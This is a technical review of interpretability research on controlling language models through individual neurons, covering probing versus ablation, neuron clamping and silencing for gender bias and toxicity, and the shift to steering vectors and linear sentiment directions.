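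Zeroing either number unit did not noticeably affect the shortest sentences, so the network must also store number elsewhere. A linear classifier given every unit except these two could predict the subject's number for several words after the subject. When a second noun of the other number appeared, its predictions reversed, because the remaining units register the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units. Zeroing all ten lowered accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten.

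A probe applied at the subject would rank these ten units highly, because each separates singular from plural subjects very well there. Ablation on the hard sentences finds only the two long-range units. The network uses both kinds, but for different sentences, so a ranking by causal effect depends on the test sentences. The main findings also held in networks trained from different random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues showed that the model uses these units, but they did not test control, for example by setting a unit to its plural value to turn "greets" into "greet".

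### Three ways to rank the same neurons

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021, published at a conference in 2022), Antverg and Belinkov compared the two approaches directly. They studied layers 2, 7 and 12 of two transformers trained on many languages, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and treated each of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output as a neuron. They used 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number, gender and case, in nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish. Not every language has every attribute, so this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

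Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings:

- **Linear**, adapted from the method of Dalvi and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from all 768 neurons. It ranks each neuron by the average size of its weights in the classifier.
- **Gaussian**, which Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell published in 2020, fits bell curves to the activations for each value of the attribute. It picks the neuron that predicts best alone, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and so on.
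- **Probeless**, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, needs no classifier. It ranks neurons by the differences between their average activations for each value of the attribute.

The Probeless score of neuron i is

rᵢ = sum of |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)| over all pairs of values z and z′

where qᵢ(z) is the neuron's average activation on words with the value z. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, this amounts to the gap between two averages. Probeless ignores the spread around those averages, so it would rank neuron A in the invented example above neuron B. (Later researchers used the same difference of averages, taken over all neurons at once, as a steering vector.)

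The Linear ranking also depends on how its classifier is trained. With an L1 penalty, a neuron can rank near the bottom just because another neuron carries the same information. Dalvi and colleagues combined L1 with an L2 penalty, which spreads the weight across such neurons, so that the ranking could pick out both single neurons and groups.

The rankings partly overlap. For every configuration, their top 100 lists shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. Probeless was the most consistent between languages. For grammatical number, for example, 70 of its top 100 neurons were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Gaussian rarely selected the same neurons for an attribute in different languages.

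### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Earlier studies usually evaluated a neuron ranking by giving only its top k neurons to the probe that had produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identify is that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they gave both the Linear and the Gaussian classifier seven rankings: the three above, their reverses, and a random order.

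In almost half of the configurations, every ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as hoped. In many of the others, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the Linear classifier with its own best neurons. In some configurations, the Linear classifier had the same kind of advantage over the Gaussian one.

The Gaussian classifier's advantage came partly from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov tested for this with a control task that gave each word an arbitrary label. Once the classifiers had enough neurons, the gap between real and control accuracy was always smaller for the Gaussian classifier, a sign that it was memorising more. Its failures came from neurons whose activations do not follow a bell curve. Adding them could lower its accuracy, sometimes to below that of always guessing the most common value.

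A probe didn't always do best with its own ranking. With small sets of neurons, the Linear classifier did better with Gaussian's. Overall, Gaussian gave the best ranking for small sets and Linear for large ones, with Probeless usually behind both. Each classifier still generally did better with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones, so all three rankings contain information about where an attribute is encoded.

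### The best predictors were not the best levers

The second pitfall is that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the neurons. To test whether it does, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k neurons of each ranking in one layer, at every word with the relevant attribute. They then ran the rest of the model and looked at the words it predicted. The input sentences had no words hidden, so the model's task was essentially to reproduce each word. They ran this test in English, Spanish and French, the languages in their study that their software for analysing the predicted words supported.

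Their measure of success is stricter than the one in the translation experiments, which could count a word with the wrong meaning as a success. The new word must have the same dictionary form as the original but a different value of the attribute. In a tense experiment, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not. The success rate is the share of all predictions that meet this standard.

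Zeroing neurons hardly worked. In most configurations, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase errors. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. In some configurations, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking even gave better results than starting from the top.

Shifting them was much more effective. Each chosen neuron moved towards its average for the desired value:

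new activation = old activation + α × (average for desired value − average for current value)

The coefficient α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and declines to 0 for the lowest. If the top neuron averages 0.4 on past-tense verbs and −0.3 on present-tense ones, changing past to present shifts its activation by 8 × (−0.7), or −5.6. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on separate sentences. Lower values changed fewer words as intended, and higher ones also caused more errors.

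For gender in Spanish, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest in layer 2 changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of predictions, while another 12% were wrong in some other way. Zeroing the same neurons produced no such changes and an error rate of 1%. Someone who tried only ablation could therefore have wrongly concluded that these neurons can't affect gender.

As the experimenters shifted more neurons, the success rate rose and then levelled off. The table shows the rate at that point in multilingual BERT, averaged here over the three layers. The last column gives the average number of neurons that Probeless needed to reach it.

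| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless | Neurons shifted (Probeless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 42% | 34% | 39% | 30 |
| English number | 8% | 4% | 11% | 83 |
| Spanish tense | 22% | 15% | 27% | 60 |
| Spanish number | 26% | 18% | 33% | 57 |
| Spanish gender | 28% | 24% | 35% | 47 |
| French tense | 11% | 5% | 12% | 77 |
| French number | 15% | 12% | 26% | 70 |
| French gender | 16% | 13% | 20% | 50 |

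Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute, language and layer. Linear was best in the other five, including all three for English tense. In the probing experiments, by contrast, Gaussian had been best for small sets of neurons and Probeless had usually been last. Antverg and Belinkov took this contrast as further evidence that Gaussian's success at prediction may come more from its classifier's ability to memorise than from its choice of neurons.

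The test also favors Probeless, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, which is the same quantity that Probeless ranks by. Probeless therefore picks the neurons that the method will move furthest. With α at 8, neuron A in the invented example would move by 8 and neuron B by only 1.6. This advantage is partly legitimate, because a neuron whose activation differs more between singular and plural words may pass on more of the difference. But multiplying the difference by eight also multiplies Probeless's advantage. A similar bias may explain why the reversed rankings had no effect on the output. The neurons at the bottom of the Probeless ranking have nearly equal averages, so the method hardly changes them. Moving every set of neurons by the same total distance would give a fairer comparison.

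Probeless's lead was smaller in XLM-R, where it had the highest success rate in 11 combinations and Linear in eight, with five ties. Success rates were generally higher in models trained on a single language, up to 61% for Spanish number after a shift of 30 neurons. French tense was a clear exception to Probeless's lead in these models, with Linear reaching 17% to 36%, depending on the layer, and Probeless only 9% to 13%.

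The Spanish results may also help explain why Bau and colleagues had so much trouble changing gender. In multilingual BERT, the success rate was higher for Spanish gender than for tense. Antverg and Belinkov intervened on all words with a gender, which in Spanish include articles and many adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form. A noun with a fixed gender can't count as a success, because success requires the dictionary form to stay the same. This fits the idea that the low rate in translation came partly from Spanish nouns rather than from how the network stores gender, although the two models differ in many other ways.

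These experiments show more control than ablation could, but less than a writer would want. Probeless often selected neurons that the model also uses for other purposes, so errors were fairly common. The model also only had to change words in a sentence it was given. Antverg and Belinkov did not test, for example, whether the same shifts would produce a coherent passage in the past tense.

### How researchers judged neuron-level control in 2022

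In their 2022 survey, Sajjad and colleagues described most of the research on applications, including control, as preliminary. They observed that most studies did not consider causal effects either when choosing neurons or when evaluating those choices. Researchers also had no agreed set of correct neurons for any property, so they could not compare methods against a common standard.

Bau and colleagues had noticed that most of the neurons most important for translation have little to do with grammar. The survey cites Dalvi and colleagues, who found that removing neurons for grammatical and semantic properties damaged translation less than removing the top neurons in a ranking made without labels.

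In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues left open whether every property can be controlled, how to find the neurons that control it, and whether control becomes harder when a property is spread over many neurons. Antverg and Belinkov's results partly answer the first question, since English number and French tense in multilingual BERT barely responded to interventions on neurons chosen by any of their three rankings. Sajjad and colleagues also criticised most methods for ignoring interactions between neurons, which Ernst and colleagues' 2026 method addresses by taking interactions across layers into account.

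In one newer area of research, a language model writes a short description of what a neuron in another model responds to, such as "legal clauses". Researchers still mostly test these descriptions by using them to predict activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that did this and only three that intervened on the model and examined its output. The descriptions often predict activations poorly. In the study that established the method, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

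## 2021–2026: changing gendered output by forcing or silencing groups of neurons

Vig and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2's gender bias passes through each neuron, but only when the model predicts the next word. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) had the model generate longer text. They clamped a handful of neurons until GPT-2 continued sentences such as "The nurse said that" with "he" as often as with "she". Other researchers have since silenced neurons in newer models to try to remove the bias. Both methods can change gendered wording, but it is much less clear that silencing removes stereotypes rather than the model's knowledge of gender.

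### Expert units

Suau and colleagues, who work at Apple, call a neuron an expert unit for a concept if its activation is a good detector of that concept in the text the model reads. A neuron here is one output of a linear layer in the attention or MLP part of a transformer block, which gives GPT-2 large 414,720 of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept, and a larger set, also of at most 1,000, that don't.
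2. Run the model on every sentence and record each neuron's highest activation in it.
3. Score each neuron by how well these peaks separate the two sets.
4. Clamp the k best neurons to their average peak on the sentences with the concept, and let the model write.

The score in step 3 is average precision. The sentences are sorted by the neuron's peak activation, highest first. For each sentence that contains the concept, the share of sentences up to and including it that contain the concept is calculated, and the score is the average of these shares. For example, if only the first, second and fourth sentences are about birds, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the score is 0.92. A neuron that ranks every sentence about birds above all the others scores 1.

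Because the clamped value is an average of peak activations, each unit stays throughout the text at a level it would normally reach only at the word in a sentence that activates it most.

Suau and colleagues think this exploits something the model already does. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | concept) ∝ p(concept | text) × p(text)

so a model can write about birds by choosing text that is plausible and that also looks like text about birds. Their hypothesis is that the expert units supply the first factor on the right and the rest of the model supplies the second. Clamping more units strengthens the first factor until it overwhelms the second. In their samples from GPT-2 large, which all begin "Once upon a time", 40 clamped bird units gave a sentence about treasures and a horse, 60 gave house sparrows, and 200 gave "bird, bird bird bird". Even 200 is only 0.048% of the units.

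Detector quality also seems to matter. For "smoke" and "gold", whose best units scored above 0.999, the printed samples are fluent and on topic. For one sense of "work", whose best unit scored 0.85, the model either ignored the concept or repeated the word.

### Equal numbers of "he" and "she"

For the gender experiment, Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with the 17 sentence templates from the 2020 study to make 1,037 openings. They found expert units for "woman" and "man" in GPT-2 medium, clamped from 0 to 300 of them at a time, and sampled 100 continuations for each opening at each setting. The parity point is the number of clamped units at which "she" and "her" are as probable as "he" and "his".

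The median parity point was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". Fifteen units are less than 0.01% of the model's units, a far smaller share than the 4% that Vig and colleagues had to replace. But Vig and colleagues aimed for the full effect of changing the profession to "man" or "woman", which goes far beyond parity. Suau and colleagues held their units at peak values and stopped when the pronouns balanced.

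They compared their method with two others that steer GPT-2. FUDGE adjusts the next-word probabilities using a separately trained network, which estimates whether the desired topic will come up later. PPLM uses gradients to shift the model's internal states so that a listed word becomes more likely. The table gives the median perplexity of the generated text at parity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here the original GPT, so lower values mean more ordinary text.

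| Method | Perplexity at parity, inducing "woman" | Perplexity at parity, inducing "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM | 288.2 | 262.5 |

In the easiest tenth of openings, one unit was enough to reach parity, and perplexity at the low end was about 63.5. Unmodified text probably has a similar perplexity, which would mean that reaching parity typically raised perplexity by about 6 points for "woman" and 1 point for "man".

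The comparison with FUDGE and PPLM is less fair than it looks. Suau and colleagues gave both methods a list of one word, "woman" or "man", although the test counts pronouns. When FUDGE reaches parity, the probability that the text contains the listed word is above 0.9, so much of its extra perplexity may come from forcing that word in. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that a better list might help. PPLM's parity means little, because the difference between the pronouns shrinks to zero as the text becomes incoherent and words for either gender disappear.

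Two other results support the choice of units. First, openings with a stronger initial bias needed more units. With bias measured as "she" minus "he", the correlations were −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". Of the 16 openings that needed more than 20 "man" units, 15 were about nurses. This pattern makes sense if the units counteract the bias, but it also means no single setting balances every sentence. Second, Suau and colleagues used two openings to compare clamping the top 30 units with clamping lower-ranked groups of 30 and ten random groups of 30. The top 30 worked best.

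Text with balanced pronouns can still have gender-biased content. With 30 "woman" units clamped, the warrior in one continuation of "The warrior desired that" hopes to be with her lover, and in another she hopes to bear children. The units detect text about women, so clamping them may also add other things common in such text.

### Later methods that keep the input's influence

Suau and colleagues reported that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept. The same group returned to this problem in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which tries to reduce toxic language. Zeroing a few experts helped somewhat, but in MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing more than 2,000 made the text both less fluent and more toxic. Their alternative, AurA, turns each neuron down according to its skill as a detector:

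new activation = 2 × (1 − AUROC) × old activation

AUROC is the probability that the neuron's peak activation is higher on a random toxic sentence than on a random harmless one. AurA leaves a neuron unchanged if its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, or lower. It halves the activation of a neuron at 0.75 and sets a neuron at 1 to zero. A partly reduced activation still varies with the input, so the neuron can still pass on some information.

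In MPT-7B, AurA lowered a standard toxicity score from 0.333 to 0.187, while zeroing lowered it only to 0.290. Zeroing did better in Mistral-7B, lowering the score from 0.380 to 0.103, compared with 0.173 for AurA, and the two methods had similar perplexity. So zeroing can remove a concept, but how well it works depends heavily on the model and the number of neurons.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, went further and fitted a small formula to each neuron:

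new activation = ω × old activation + β

ω and β are chosen so that the neuron's activations on one kind of text, such as toxic sentences, roughly match the distribution of its activations on another kind. In these terms, the 2022 method sets ω to 0 and β to a fixed value, AurA sets β to 0, and methods that add a vector set ω to 1. With the fitted values, the neuron's activation still varies with the input but stays near its range in the desired text. A separate parameter, from 0 to 1, controls how much of the change is applied.

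### Silencing neurons to reduce gender bias

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) report that silencing 50 neurons reduces gender bias without harming other abilities. They put 500 everyday words, such as "nurse", "nurturing" and "knitting", into pairs of sentences like "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman". They then looked for the neurons in Llama-7B responsible for the difference between the paired sentences. When the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 20 is positive, it raises the probability of "herself", "mother" and "sister" and lowers the probability of "himself", "father" and "brother". Its activation was 1.09 after "The nurse is a" and −0.03 after "The guard is a".

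The search also found neurons that had little to do with gender in particular. Zeroing two of these, both in layer 2, reduced accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that such neurons support common words in general and so rank highly for "woman" as they would for many other words. To avoid these neurons, Yu and Ananiadou excluded those that act mainly at the marker at the start of every text. They then masked each of the 150 remaining candidates in turn, measured the effect on bias and arithmetic, and chose 50 to silence.

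The table compares the result in Llama-7B with silencing 50 neurons chosen by their own earlier ranking, which has no such filter. StereoSet and WinoGender are standard tests of bias.

| Test | Original model | 50 filtered neurons | 50 unfiltered neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score (higher is better) | 58.5 | 61.6 | 70.4 |
| WinoGender gap (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.5% | 63.5% | 28.5% |
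| Arithmetic | 51.9% | 52.0% | 2.0% |

The filtered neurons give a modest improvement at almost no cost. But the best bias scores belong to the model that can no longer read or add. The StereoSet score allows this because it multiplies two things:

score = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

The language score is how often the model chooses a sensible completion over a nonsensical one, and s is how often it chooses the stereotyped completion over the anti-stereotyped one. A model with a language score of 90 and an s of 67.5 gets a combined score of 58.5. A damaged model with a language score of only 70 but an s of 50 gets 70. An s of 50 raises the combined score whether the model has no preference for the stereotype or doesn't understand the sentence.

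Tests of reading and arithmetic detect general damage to a model, but would miss damage limited to how it handles gender. There is some reason to worry about such damage with the neuron in layer 20, because the words it promotes include "mother" and "sister", which are female by definition. Yu and Ananiadou did not test whether the edited model still treated these words as female.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) also reports success, on a different task. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form, and silenced the neurons associated with the two forms they had not asked for. Two raters judged 200 outputs with the intervention and 200 without. The share with the requested gender rose from 85% to 99% according to one rater, and from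 87% to 94% according to the other. The share that preserved the meaning rose from 98% to 100% according to one rater, but fell from 93% to 86% according to the other.

The word counts show a much smaller effect. The share of words with the requested gender rose by at most 0.9 percentage points, and by far less in most settings. For comparison, correcting two gendered words in every tenth sentence of the larger dataset, where sentences average about 19 tokens, would add about one point. For neutral rewriting, the share rose in only one of four combinations of model and dataset. Since the prompt already specified the gender, the experiment tests whether silencing neurons helps a model follow an instruction, not whether it stops the model from defaulting to female words for nurses.

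### "Nurse" and "mother" in GKnow

Suau and colleagues left out occupations that are gendered by definition, so they could not tell whether an intervention removed only a stereotype or removed gender altogether. Suppose a model gives "she" seven times the probability of "he" after "the nurse", and fifty times after "the mother". An intervention that brings both ratios to 1 also removes the gender that is part of the meaning of "mother", but on a test made up of nurses it gets the same score as one that changes only the ratio for "nurse".

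In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a benchmark that tests factual and stereotypical gender separately. They count gender as factual if it is part of a word's meaning, as with "sister" or "king", and as stereotypical if people merely associate it with the word, as with "nurse" or "pilot". For example, "The sister is nice, isn't" tests factual gender, and "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests stereotypical gender. Other prompts require the model to give the gender itself, a name or a noun. Names and pronouns count as factual cues. The full set has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992 to study Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B.

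They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the connections between a model's components that preserve most of its behaviour on a task (here at least 80%) when all the other connections are ablated. In Llama, the circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped person fully recovered the model's performance at stating the gender that goes with a pronoun. This is some evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism for gender, but both use the same question format, and some of the shared connections may just handle the question.

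For the neuron experiment, Veloso and Schütze used prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped person, such as "the nurturing person". They scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients:

score = a × average slope of P as the neuron goes from 0 to a

Here a is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the expected answer, such as "Female". They measured the slope of P at 20 points from 0 to a. Because slope times distance gives the change in P, the score approximates how much P would fall if they zeroed that neuron alone.

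They then zeroed the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons together. The table shows Llama's average probabilities for the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral answer ("they" or "person"). The last column is the ratio of expected to opposite, calculated from these averages.

| Neurons zeroed | Prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stereotyped | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 2.3 |
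| None | Factual | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 12.8 |
| 10 | Stereotyped | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| 10 | Factual | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 11.4 |
| 50 | Stereotyped | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 2.0 |
| 50 | Factual | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 6.5 |

Zeroing 50 neurons reduced the expected answer's share by about 21 points on stereotyped prompts, but also by almost 12 points on factual prompts, about one in ten of which no longer got the right answer. Veloso and Schütze conclude that bias and factual gender are severely entangled, so ablation is an unreliable way to remove bias.

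The result looks even worse when the probability of the expected gender is divided by that of the opposite one. On stereotyped prompts, this ratio barely changed, and nearly all the lost probability went to the neutral answer. On factual prompts, the ratio halved. The intervention made Llama less likely to mention gender after "nurse", but barely reduced its bias when it did, and weakened its association of words such as "sister" and "brother" with the correct gender.

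The method of choosing neurons may explain this. A neuron scores highly if it raises the probability of "Female", even if it raises that of "Male" just as much, so some of the selected neurons may promote gender words in general. Scoring neurons by the difference between their effects on the two answers would avoid this. The neutral answers also may not be an improvement, because most of the pronoun templates are tag questions, and "The nurse is nice, isn't they" is not standard English.

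### Random neurons and "stereotypical-only" neurons

Zeroing 10 or 50 random neurons in Llama changed none of the shares by more than 0.02 percentage points, so the effect depends on which neurons the experimenters choose. This control doesn't show that the selected neurons are specific to gender, because most random neurons probably do very little in any given sentence. The two neurons that ruined Llama-7B's arithmetic, for example, would also have had a larger effect than a random set.

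General damage could thus explain some of the lost factual gender. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed five highly ranked neurons in OLMo, the number of personal pronouns among its top ten predictions fell from 308 to 130 across a set of pronoun prompts, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. Llama shows less sign of such damage. Even with 50 neurons zeroed, the probability of nonsensical completions on StereoSet rose only from 8.5% to 9.8%, which was not statistically significant. The probability of the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, which was not significant either, so the intervention did not clearly reduce bias on this test.

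To spare the shared neurons, Veloso and Schütze zeroed only the Llama neurons that were on the list for stereotyped prompts but not on the factual lists. This preserved factual gender but did not reduce the stereotype. With 50 such neurons zeroed, the share of the expected answer on stereotyped prompts rose from 67.7% to 68.0%, and no final answers changed.

The likely reason is that the neurons with the largest effects affect the output for both kinds of prompt, so excluding the shared ones leaves only weak ones. For example, one neuron in OLMo's last layer lowers the probability of "she", "her" and "woman". It ranks highly for predicting pronouns after names, after words like "sister" and after words like "nurse". The stereotype could also depend on hundreds of weak neurons that affect nothing else, which a test of 50 neurons would miss.

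The balance between the two kinds of damage varies with the model and the method. Setting the 50 neurons to their average instead of zero was milder in Llama, where the expected answer fell to 61.5% on stereotyped prompts and 88.2% on factual ones. In OLMo it fell from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotyped prompts, but from 90.1% to 57.5% on factual ones. The ratio of expected to opposite on OLMo's factual prompts dropped from 11.3 to 2.3, about the same as its original ratio for stereotypes. (Both zero and average values can be abnormal inputs for the later layers.)

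### Measuring the difference

To tell whether an intervention reduces a model's bias or its knowledge of gender, researchers need to test it both on prompts that indicate gender and on prompts that don't, and measure the gap between the two genders in each. A successful method closes the gap where the text gives no information about gender and preserves it where the text does. DiFair, a 2023 benchmark that Veloso and Schütze also used, has sentences of both kinds. Zeroing 10 neurons in Llama had nearly the opposite effect. The gap fell significantly on sentences with a gender cue, from 45.6 to 40.3 points, but the drop on neutral sentences, from 6.5 to 5.8, was not significant. The sample was small, with 63 neutral sentences and 49 with a cue.

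Evaluations need to count neutral answers separately, as GKnow does, because a smaller gap between masculine and feminine words can mean either that the model chooses more evenly or that it avoids both. PPLM's false parity in the 2022 experiment shows why the distinction matters. Evaluations also need to include unrelated tasks such as reading and arithmetic, since a model that has lost its general abilities will also fail on "mother".

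Yu and Ananiadou tested unrelated tasks and Veloso and Schütze tested factual gender, but neither pair tested both. Their results don't contradict each other. GKnow shows that zeroing the top neurons of an unfiltered ranking damages the model's knowledge of factual gender, but Yu and Ananiadou filtered their ranking, which may have preserved that knowledge. Editing their 50 neurons and testing the model on GKnow's prompts would settle the question for those neurons. Until then, the rise in their StereoSet score from 58.5 to 61.6 could reflect either less stereotyping or weaker knowledge of factual gender.

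## 2022–2026: from setting a neuron to adding a vector

From 2022, many researchers stopped choosing individual neurons and instead added a vector to the model's hidden state. Clamping a neuron also adds a vector, but one that points along a single coordinate axis, which is often a poor choice of direction.

### A clamped neuron as an added vector

Let h be a transformer's hidden state at one layer and one token, with coordinates h₁, h₂ and so on, and let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Clamping neuron i to the value c produces

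new h = h + (c − hᵢ)eᵢ

Clamping the neuron adds a vector whose size depends on the input, because it equals the distance between hᵢ and c. Shifting the neuron by a fixed amount adds the same vector for every input, which is activation steering with a vector that has only one non-zero entry.

A unit inside an MLP is not a coordinate of the hidden state. It affects the hidden state through its output weights, a vector wⱼ with one number for each coordinate. If gⱼ is the unit's activation, the MLP adds g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … to the hidden state (plus a constant in some models). Clamping unit j to c changes one term of this sum, so

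new h = h + (c − gⱼ)wⱼ

Setting one MLP neuron adds a multiple of its output vector, wⱼ, to the hidden state. For example, silencing Yu and Ananiadou's gender neuron after "The nurse is a" subtracts 1.09 times its output vector. Most of the numbers in wⱼ are usually non-zero, so setting one neuron usually changes most of the hidden state. But the MLP units in BERT's base version offer only 3,072 directions per layer, whereas a steering vector can point in any direction.

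The most common steering vector also follows from clamping. Suppose a researcher sets every neuron of the hidden state, not just the best k, to its average over texts with the desired property. Each state h then moves by (desired average − h). Over all texts with the current property, the average movement is

desired average − current average

The added vector is the difference between the class means. In an invented example with three neurons, two negative sentences have the states (0.2, −0.9, 0.5) and (−0.4, −0.7, 0.1), which average (−0.1, −0.8, 0.3). Positive sentences average (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Clamping all three neurons to the positive average gives both negative sentences the same state, which erases the differences between them. Adding this difference of means, (0.2, 1.4, 0), instead gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.7, 0.1). These states also average (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but they remain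 distinct.

Antverg and Belinkov's 2021 method came close to this. It shifted each neuron by a multiple of its difference in means, with larger multiples for higher-ranked neurons. With the same multiple for all 768 neurons, it would have added a scaled difference-of-means vector.

### The cost of using one axis

Suppose a model represents sentiment along a direction v of length 1 that involves 25 neurons equally. Each of v's 25 non-zero entries is then 1/√25, or 0.2. The amount of sentiment in a state h is the sum of h's coordinates, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. Pushing one of the 25 neurons by 1 therefore raises sentiment by only 0.2. The rest of the push, which has length √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98, is at right angles to v and changes whatever else the model represents with that neuron.

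The table shows three ways to raise sentiment by a full 1.

| Neurons pushed | Push on each | Length of the whole change | Length of the part that misses sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

A single neuron thus needs a large value, and most of the resulting change is unrelated to the property being controlled. This may be one reason for the extreme settings in Bau and colleagues' translation experiments. If their Chinese model had represented tense equally in all 500 units of the layer, setting one neuron to −50 would have moved the activations only about 2.2 along the tense direction. They did not measure how widely the model spread tense across units, so other explanations remain possible.

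The last row assumes that the researcher knows v exactly. A badly estimated vector can miss by as much as a single neuron does.

### Where steering vectors came from

The algebra relates the two methods, but it does not show that the researchers who developed one had learned from the other. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) cites no work on adding vectors to hidden states earlier than *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, from 2022. The following year, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* computed vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers ran the model on both prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. Later versions average these differences over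 many pairs, which makes the vector less dependent on the wording of any one prompt.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) cites the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues for both its general approach and activation patching, and it also uses the 2023 steering method. Other papers use similar interventions but do not cite the early work on the sentiment unit, the translation neurons or mediation analysis. These include Xie's paper, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), the last two of which steer models through individual neurons. The sentiment unit and translation neuron experiments are therefore called "precursors" here because they made similar interventions earlier. Later researchers are not known to have built on them.

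### One direction for sentiment

Radford and colleagues had found sentiment concentrated in one unit of an LSTM. Tigges and colleagues asked whether transformers represent sentiment along one direction. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the models on invented reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and recorded the hidden state at the adjective. They then computed a sentiment direction from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives using five methods, including taking the difference of means and using the weights of a logistic regression.

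The five directions were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, it was 0.99 between the difference-of-means and logistic regression directions, and at least 0.73 between any two of the five. It never exceeded 0.03 between any of the five and a random direction.

None of the directions was concentrated in a few neurons. Tigges and colleagues expected this, because the coordinates of a transformer's hidden state have no special status. The layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and have the same model, apart from details such as normalisation. This is not true of an LSTM, because its gates act on each unit separately. The difference fits Radford and colleagues' second guess about the sentiment unit.

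To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues paired texts of opposite sentiment and exchanged only the part of the hidden state that lies along it. If h is the state for one text, h′ the state for the other, and d the direction with length 1, then

new h = h + ((h′ − h) · d)d

This method applies counterfactual replacement to a direction instead of a neuron. The table shows how often it reversed Pythia-1.4B's preference between positive and negative answers. The second test used phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but the directions came only from the invented reviews.

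| How the direction was found | Invented reviews reversed | SST phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest effect on the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference between two automatically found clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Main direction of variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The search for the largest effect adjusts the direction until exchanging it changes the output as much as possible, so it should do well on the invented reviews. Its lead on SST is more informative, because it had no SST phrases to learn from. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the logistic regression's direction was slightly better at identifying positive and negative words, with 89% accuracy against 86%. As in the research on neurons, the direction that predicts sentiment best is not the one that controls the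 output best. This comparison is loose, because the two tests used different models and the percentages in the table are for whichever layer worked best.

The published version of the study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), removed the direction from Pythia-2.8B by setting the component along it to its average at every token and layer. The tests included only texts that the intact model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% on SST sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and to 57% on the longer IMDB reviews. Removing random directions changed accuracy on the SST sentences by less than 1%. Unlike in Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment unit, the model had to produce its own answer without the direction.

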